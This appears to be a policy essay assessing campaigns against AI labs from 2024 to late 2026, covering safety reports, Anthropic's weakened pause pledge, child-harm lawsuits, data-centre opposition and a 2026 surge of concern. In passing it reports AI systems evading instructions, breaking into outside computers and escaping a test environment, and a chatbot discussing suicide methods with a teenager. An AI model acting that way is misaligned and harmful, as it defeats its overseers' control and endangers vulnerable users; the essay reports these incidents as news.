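On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable AI model available, free for anyone to use, but published no information about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April a Google manager said the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken promises to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added a mention of unnamed outside testers on 28 April.

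PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The first was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A late report is poor evidence that Google broke this commitment, since Google could have tested the model before deployment and written up the results afterwards. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of the commitment. The second was to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment. PauseAI had a much better case here, because Google did not answer when journalists asked whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

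PauseAI called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office for 30 June and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's largest so far. It also asked its British members to email their MPs about an open letter, which sixty parliamentarians had signed by the time PauseAI published it on 29 August. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each release and the dates of their tests.

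These demands were well chosen, because each would have closed a gap that Google had used or could use. For example, Google could no longer have postponed the report by calling a release experimental. But Google agreed to none of the demands. It told Nolan that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", the AI Security Institute.

Google gave TIME more detail, naming three of its outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and acknowledging that it had given the AI Security Institute the model only after the public release. A complaint about paperwork had therefore led Google to disclose a more serious problem, since government testers who receive a model after its release cannot warn anyone beforehand that it is dangerous.

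Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3, in November 2025. At launch, it published a model card, named the same three testers and said that the AI Security Institute had received early access. The campaign may have contributed, but Google also had legal reasons to improve. California's SB 53, which was due to take effect within weeks, requires the largest developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act had also begun to impose duties on makers of general-purpose models. Neither law came from the Gemini campaign, and California legislators had been working on such rules since early 2024.

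The letter probably improved PauseAI's access to Parliament more than it raised public concern. One signatory, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, said that companies which treat commitments as optional risk "a dangerous race" to deploy more powerful AI. A person could sign because Google had broken a promise and, in doing so, also endorse a warning about the race. ControlAI's 125 signatories backed a much stranger claim, about extinction, so comparing their number with the letter's total doesn't show which group used its time better.

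Another group soon made a larger demand of Google DeepMind. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi protested outside its office and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to pausing if other labs did the same. According to Stop The AI Race, which Trazzi later organised, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos the following January that he would be open to this. His answer was much weaker than a signed commitment, and there is no sign that the row over the safety report influenced it.

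### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic itself announced the change to its scaling policy on 24 February 2026 and gave its reasons. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that most mainstream coverage still described the change as a retreat from a core safety promise. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not have helped anyone.

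Anthropic's old promise was weaker than the headlines suggested. GovAI points to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and a later version broadened the exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and raises it if other companies raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

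But Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Habryka says they told him so more than a dozen times, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from hackers working for governments. In an online exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. This belief was part of why researchers had joined Anthropic and critics had held back.

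#### A complaint without a demand

Critics of the change disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Habryka thought the old policy had been unworkable, so Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still face consequences for breaking its word. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and thanked the company for admitting the change in advance. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had never thought highly of the policy, called the announcement a signal that Anthropic was "open for business".

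GovAI initially disliked the change but came to mildly favour it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. GovAI mainly worried that Anthropic would still assess its own work and that other labs would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

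Anthropic made small revisions in the following weeks. On 2 April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which fell short of the obligation some people had wanted. On 29 April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses GovAI's first worry, though the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

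No law prevents a lab from weakening its promises in this way. SB 53 allows penalties for a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. An advocate who wants a promise to last therefore needs a legislature to write the promise into law.

#### The demand for a conditional pause

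Stop the AI Race asked the head of every major lab to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. This demand directly addressed Anthropic's explanation. A lab that says it cannot stop alone has no obvious reason to refuse, since the promise does not require it to pause until its competitors join.

*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens of people marched for an AI pause in San Francisco on 21 March. The group marched again in July, joined by the novelist Robin Sloan, who explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed away from a vaguer protest against AI. His account can't show how many other marchers felt the same, but it suggests that a larger demand can be more attractive than a smaller one if people can see exactly what it asks for.

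Trazzi had been making this demand for months before Anthropic changed its policy, but the change gave the campaign a new argument. According to Trazzi, the group later raised its demands again and called a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city.

#### The delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to work on safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. In Holmström's terms, Anthropic was moving people from the commercial task to the safety tasks, the opposite of what critics of publicity fear.

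The evidence doesn't justify crediting the February critics with Anthropic's training delay. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes pressure that had grown in recent months as AI models appeared to evade instructions. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned and a coalition of safety advocates had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Any of these could have mattered more than a policy change made nine months earlier.

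Amodei had not come to agree with the February critics either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted laws that would slow development. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 of the scaling policy, in force since July, was still current on 2 December. The delay is therefore the company's own decision, which it can reverse at any time.

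Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. This counts against the view that investors would punish a lab for the slightest delay, but a six-week delay costs far less than the open-ended pause that the old policy seemed to promise. Mowshowitz had said in the spring that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. A six-week delay probably doesn't meet that test, especially since the share price rose.

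Publicity about the scaling policy could hardly distract people from catastrophic risk, because reporters had to mention the risk to explain what Anthropic had promised. The more likely competitor for attention was the news that the US Defense Department was threatening Anthropic. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the policy change to those threats. Many people who might have criticised Anthropic over the pledge were inclined to defend it against the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises and, in the same essay, gave it credit for standing firm in that dispute.

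### Harm to children and vulnerable users

Parents and their lawyers, rather than safety advocates, drew public attention to the harm chatbots can do to children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

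On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, just under five weeks later. Character.AI announced in October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

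These concessions took longer to win than Google's first safety report but probably cost the companies much more. The plaintiffs could ask a court for damages and internal documents, and the US Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee both took up the issue in September 2025. The issue was therefore getting attention in several of Hilgartner and Bosk's arenas at once.

California made some of the protections compulsory. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 could produce wider obligations, but it is too early to know.

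Some deaths followed terrible conversations with chatbots, but it is much harder to establish how often chatbots cause such deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people each week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of those people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Because OpenAI disclosed the estimate itself, advocates who use it only as an accusation add to the disclosure penalty.

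#### How the issue helped frontier safety

The Raines' complaint alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week to launch it before a Google announcement. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024, citing people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI squeezed them into about a week. The allegation ties Adam's death to the race between labs, as reporters in Zhu's study tied the Gulf War to the recession. A reader who accepts it can see why competition could also lead a lab to release something far more dangerous.

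Concern about children also gave officials a reason to use powers they already had. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, wrote to OpenAI about the recent deaths. Their agreement with OpenAI the following month confirmed that a safety committee under its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. That power covers catastrophic risks as well as harm to children. The attorneys general might have insisted on the committee's powers anyway, though, because other groups had been pressing them about the restructuring for a year.

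An earlier vote may have mattered more. In mid-2025, Congress considered a proposal to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise on the proposal, saying it could let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. If it had passed, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. Many state officials opposed the proposal for other reasons, but child safety gave Republican senators an argument they could use with their voters.

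#### How legislators could trade one issue for the other

The same popularity lets politicians protect children while giving up on catastrophic risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws. He told them to leave state child-safety laws alone but did not exempt laws on frontier models. A senator could vote for a bill like that and tell parents it kept the protections they cared about.

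In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz sees room for federal law to override the states on matters such as child safety and deepfakes, but not on frontier regulation. This is consistent with his ranking of the risks, but safety advocates who are tempted to take the same position could easily lose the support of parents who campaign on child safety. Most of these parents have not campaigned on loss of control, and there is no particular reason to think they will. Their lawyers and organisations have mainly moved on to seeking further protections for children.

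### Data centres

Opposition to data centres came from residents who mostly had no interest in AI policy. They complained about electricity bills, noise, water and lost farmland, and usually asked a council to refuse a permit. The movement became national in late 2025 and early 2026. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders also called for one, partly to slow AI down.

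Lichtenberg cites three polling and research organisations that found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. The ballot measures in November, 40 of which went against the industry, were the most visible result.

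The companies responded first on electricity prices. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for power that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic followed in February. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent of people feared higher rates. The promises address that fear but leave the companies free to build as much as before.

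Opponents have won plenty of binding rules, but most apply only locally, so a developer banned from one county may move to the next. State rules apply more widely, such as a 2025 Oregon law that puts very large electricity users in a separate class so that households do not pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need. Such a law will probably outlast the present anger, as Downs would have expected, but it makes expansion fairer without limiting it.

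#### Checking the water figures

The claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water for each email it writes has spread widely. It goes back to Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside. In 2023 they estimated that GPT-3, an older model, used half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, depending on where and when it ran. The following year, Ren and The Washington Post estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres to write a single 100-word email.

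Companies' own figures are far lower. Google said in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops, and Altman had given 0.32 millilitres for an average ChatGPT query. Google's figure covers only cooling at the data centre, not the water used to generate the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. American power generation consumes roughly 4.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour if evaporation from reservoirs is counted, which adds about 1.1 millilitres and brings the total to about 1.3. The estimate for the email is nearly 400 times higher.

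Part of that gap reflects real differences. The email was longer than many chatbot answers, GPT-4 was less efficient than recent models, and a company chooses which figures to publish. The French lab Mistral used a broader life-cycle method and got 45 millilitres for a one-page answer, which is still less than a tenth of a bottle.

National totals also make water look like a minor problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres, including those that do no AI work, directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The country's public water systems withdraw that much roughly every eleven hours. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in the same year, so the complaint about power has a much stronger basis. Both figures are now out of date, and the laboratory expected rapid growth.

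A small town can still have good reason to object to a data centre's water use. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after the city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures. When companies and councils hide how much water a site uses, residents have to rely on estimates, and the most alarming one usually spreads furthest.

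#### What exaggeration costs

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned near Santiago, Chile, could have used more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley noticed the error. The figure for the population's use was a thousand times too small because litres had been confused with cubic metres. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake.

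The exaggerated comparison mainly helped the other side, as Greenpeace's mistake about the Brent Spar had. Local opponents had not needed it. In February 2024, more than a year before the book came out, a Chilean court partly withdrew the project's permit because the environmental review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google later said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

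Altman used a similar opening in February 2026. He dismissed worries about water as "fake", citing a claim that each ChatGPT query used 17 gallons, but accepted that it was fair to worry about AI's total use of energy. An opponent who had started with electricity would have got that concession without being ridiculed over water. Safety advocates risk more, because a listener who catches them exaggerating about water has little reason to trust their claims about extinction, which are much harder to check.

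Demanding lower water use can also be a mistake. Air cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity, so a developer can meet the demand by adding to the strain on the grid.

#### Did the backlash prepare people for larger warnings?

Lichtenberg argues that it did. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, there was hardly any public opposition to data centres. By September 2026, when Coxon resigned, most of the public already distrusted the industry, and politicians had learnt that opposing it was popular.

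The timing of hostility to data centres fits the autumn surge, but fits the earlier warnings less well. Leike posted in May 2024, when few people had thought about data centres, and his post drew about six times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic did in February 2026, just as opinion was turning. View counts depend on who shares a post and what else is in the news, so this doesn't refute Lichtenberg, but it does mean that hostility to data centres cannot explain much by itself.

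Sanders is better evidence of a connection, because he made both demands. He called for a moratorium on data centres, and nine months later he was working on legislation to pause AI development, according to Lichtenberg. He may have been worried about both from the start and raised the more popular concern first. Either way, opposition to data centres gave him supporters who would not have come to a meeting about superintelligence.

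### What each campaign won

| Failing | First concession | Lasting rule by December 2026 | Larger demands that followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | After 6 days | California protects some safety staff who report dangers | Former staff asked for wider rights to speak and warned about loss of control |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report | A short report after 22 days; names of testers after 5 months | California and the EU require safety reports, mostly for other reasons | Another group asked Google DeepMind for a conditional pause |
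| Anthropic's promise to pause | None on the promise itself; a short delay nine months later | None | Stop the AI Race asked all the labs for a conditional pause |
| Harm to children | Parental controls within 5 weeks of the Raines' suit | California regulates companion chatbots | Mostly further protection for children |
| Data centres | Promises about electricity bills in early 2026 | Many local restrictions and some state rules on electricity costs | Calls for a national moratorium on data centres, and from Sanders for a pause in AI |

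The demand on OpenAI was the easiest to meet, yet it led most clearly to warnings about catastrophe. The nudge experiments might suggest the opposite, since OpenAI's quick fix could have reassured people and ended the matter. The difference may be that the winners there, OpenAI's former employees, already worried about loss of control and intended to talk about it, and the campaign gave them a platform. The Raines and the residents near data centres had other concerns, and their victories strengthened movements that safety advocates do not lead.

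Parents and residents, however, have obtained laws, ballot results and changes to products within about two years, and nobody campaigning directly for a pause has obtained anything comparable. This is partly because the parents and residents asked for less, and partly because courts and councils could grant what they asked for, whereas PauseAI and Stop the AI Race mostly had to ask the labs.

There is no clear sign that any of the five displaced concern about catastrophic risk. The closest thing to one is Trump's order to his advisers, which protected child-safety laws but not frontier AI laws. But all five coincided with rapid progress in AI, which was making people more worried about almost everything to do with it. A campaign could therefore have drawn a good deal of attention away from loss of control without a visible fall in concern.

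## The surge of attention to AI risk in autumn 2026

In September 2026 loss of control over AI became a leading news story, after two years in which lesser failings had drawn much of the publicity about labs. The record since then is only a limited test of the theories of public attention, because it covers less than three months and interest in the issues Downs wrote about took years to fade.

### The resignation and its supporters

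Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

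His main charge was about the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had got into outside computers, as Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* notes. He used these security failings as evidence for the larger warning.

Several of Anthropic's current staff supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*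 (2026) reported on 11 September that Benton and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving to independent safety research.

Lab leaders were also giving warnings. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky and supported binding rules to slow it down. The day after the resignation, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless researchers find more reliable ways to align it. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was advancing at an unsafe pace.

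Politicians also reacted quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

### The backlash

Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported that by 14 September the White House and critics in the technology industry were questioning the motives behind the warnings. A week later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The piece compared outside evaluators to what it calls the censorship industry, and criticised METR's chief executive for supporting open borders. Around this time, President Trump posted that fears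 of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

The most detailed evidence about who spread the criticism comes from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. For example, some described effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, as a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, but each spiked immediately after the resignation.

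Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups linked to the industry, such as Leading the Future. Some had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss talk of extinction as hype for AI companies.

This is good evidence that people linked to the industry took a large part in the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it. People with similar interests often respond to the same news on the same day without coordinating. Johnston found the accounts by searching for the criticisms, so his sample cannot show how typical those accounts were of everyone who doubted Coxon. He also runs The Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI labs, so he is not a neutral observer.

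Coxon's supporters had prepared too. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to share the post, and considers this normal practice. If it is, much of what Johnston found may be normal too.

Some critics claimed that the labs were exaggerating the danger to raise their share prices, win rules that only large companies could meet, or distract people from plagiarism and water use. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent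 or higher.

Alexander makes a strong case that the warnings are sincere. But this doesn't answer the complaint about distraction, because sincere warnings take up as much news coverage as cynical ones. A company can also believe its warnings and still use them to its advantage. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts who thought the two companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

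Because of the backlash, a simple count of articles would overstate how much coverage Coxon's warning received. An article about the politics of METR's chief executive, for example, would count as coverage of AI safety, but readers would learn nothing from it about whether anyone can control advanced AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI of any kind. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

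Reuters (2026) later reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

Trump had an obvious political reason to sign this, even though he had recently called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that, on AI, 76 per cent cared most about safety and 12 per cent about innovation. Only 13 per cent thought safety was Trump's priority, and 19 per cent approved of his AI policy.

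The resignation probably added to the pressure on Trump, but it was not the only factor. The summer's break-ins had already alarmed Congress, and in July more than 1,100 lab employees had asked the government to help slow AI development. The labs also had their own reasons to prefer voluntary commitments to a law.

Downs expected some of the bodies that governments create during a surge to outlast it. The most likely candidate from this surge is the Super Intelligence Force, a government body that first met in October. According to Hashim and Irwin, it commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. This puts loss of control on a government body's agenda, which is more than most campaigns about it have achieved. But a president can easily abolish a task force, and a company can abandon a voluntary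 promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of four things:

- It warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, but races to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
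- It has weakened its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

All four support one charge, that Anthropic's conduct does not match its reputation. This is a sensible way to include secondary failings, because a reader who learns about the weakened pledges also learns why they matter.

The statement does not mention exit agreements, harm to children, jobs, copyright, water or electricity. It also leaves out the cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, although these were recent and well documented. Anthropic had disclosed those cases itself, so leaving them out avoided adding to the disclosure penalty, whether or not the organisers intended this.

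Several people who campaign on the omitted subjects signed anyway, including Bill McKibben, who helped lead the protests against Keystone XL; Sarah Gardner, who co-founded the child-safety group Heat Initiative; and Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild. A statement about racing and broken pledges could therefore attract support from other movements without listing their complaints.

The signatories may not all share a concern about loss of control. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Someone could sign because they dislike Anthropic's lobbying or fear its power, without worrying about extinction. The breadth of the coalition helped the statement get attention, but it makes the signatures hard to interpret.

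The statement also contains an avoidable mistake, the claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. The main example in the accompanying announcement, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), is the February change to the scaling policy, which Anthropic publicised and explained. Without the word "quietly", the charge would have been just as serious, and Anthropic would have had less to dispute.

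Nate Soares, who signed the statement, gave a better example of Anthropic saying different things in different settings. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei said that Coxon had not been talking mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei also said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

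The signatories asked people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but did not say what the company, investors or legislators should do. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest share offering ever. The sale's success is weak evidence that the criticism had no effect, because most large investors could not have changed their plans in one day. But the timing was better for gaining publicity than for changing the sale. If the organisers had wanted to influence investors, they could have published weeks earlier and asked for something specific, such as a legal commitment to outside audits.

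### How much attention, and for how long

The most exact figures are for Coxon's post, which drew nearly 76 million views overnight and 115 million by the next day, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Johnston put the total at 173 million by 25 September. About two-thirds of those views had therefore come by the day after the post, and the next sixteen days averaged fewer than 4 million a day. Most posts fade quickly, even when interest in their subject lasts. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw the post than the view count suggests, although Lichtenberg treats the early figure as 100 million accounts.

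News coverage lasted longer than the rush to read the post. NPR was still covering the debate on 26 September, when it published McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions. A few articles can show that coverage continued, but not how much there was from week to week.

Many people already believed the warning before Coxon gave it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025, eleven months before the resignation. The survey found that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

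The surge seems to have made the issue more important to people. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the salience of AI rose more in a week than in the previous year. The same firm had already found in spring 2026 that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But these results cover AI as a whole, so some of the rise in September may have been concern about jobs or electricity bills.

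Congressional staff had a different impression of voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 6 per cent of senior staff put AI or data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most in the midterms. Staff may have underestimated public concern, or voters may have cared about AI but cared more about three other issues. Either way, advocates clearly had work to do in Washington, separate from persuading the public.

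AI did not reach the top of the public agenda in the autumn. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported in October that inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years and was now more important to them than at any other time in that period. At the end of the month, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that voters' main priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. This fits the Swedish evidence that economic trouble and war are the strongest competitors for attention. AI may still have risen in importance while remaining far below these issues.

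By mid-September, voters did not clearly associate the issue with one party. In the *Trump and AI* poll, safety was the priority for 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll published that week, slightly more people trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. The backlash could lead Republicans to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, but both polls came too early to show whether it has.

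### Comparison with Downs's stages

| Downs's stage | What happened with AI risk | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts worry but the public does not | Researchers warned for years, but most of the public already agreed by 2025 | Partial |
| Sudden alarm, with confidence in a quick solution | Alarm spread within days, but lab staff said they had no solution | Good for the alarm, poor for the confidence |
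| People realise what a solution would cost | Organised opponents attacked regulation, but voters still preferred safety | Too early to tell |
| Interest declines | Views of the post fell, but this says little about wider interest | Too early to tell |
| New institutions outlast the interest | The government set up a task force within weeks | Too early to tell |

The third stage is a change of mind among ordinary people. The backlash was not an example of it, because most of the accounts Johnston identified had opposed regulation all along.

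The third stage may still come. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and a slowdown has so far not affected those users in any way they would notice.

Loss of control is also more likely than before to stay in the news. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in late November that AI companies were facing lawsuits over it, so the issue had entered what Hilgartner and Bosk would call another arena, the courts.

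### Why this resignation spread

A good explanation of the surge should identify something that earlier warnings lacked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave up equity that would have vested two months later. This made it hard to accuse him of acting for money, but Daniel Kokotajlo had also been ready to lose a fortune in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton had already given odds of catastrophe as high as Hubinger's, and he and Jan Leike were both better known than Coxon.

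Circumstances had changed more than the argument about AI risk had. Public opinion had turned against data centres, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that more people than in past years thought AI did more harm than good. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks had dried out by September because of events such as the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. In Ungar's similar account, global warming drew little attention until the hot summer of 1988.

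The July letter fits this explanation poorly. It came after public opinion had turned against data centres and after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Yet Lichtenberg found that no episode before Coxon had produced as immediate and bipartisan a political response. A suspicious public, alarming incidents and support from insiders were therefore not enough by themselves to produce such a response.

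The two warnings differed greatly in form. The letter asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, while Coxon wrote that companies were "gambling with our lives". A story about one person giving up a job is also easier to follow than one about a petition. Coxon also had the Wall Street Journal exclusive, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

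Luck probably played a large part. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can start because a few prominent accounts happen to share a post early, and that this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. Lambert thinks that nobody, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so far. There are more plausible explanations than comparable resignations, so the evidence cannot show how much each factor contributed. Advocates can copy the plain language and the arrangement with a newspaper, but should not expect the same result.

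### What happened to the other complaints

Weekly article counts would be the best evidence on whether coverage of extinction risk displaced other AI stories. Events are weaker evidence, but they don't suggest that the other complaints about AI disappeared.

Data centres and harm to children both remained political issues. The eight states' suit against OpenAI in October and the local ballots in November gave reporters reasons to keep covering both subjects. But neither event shows that coverage held up, because campaigners and state lawyers must have started work on them before September.

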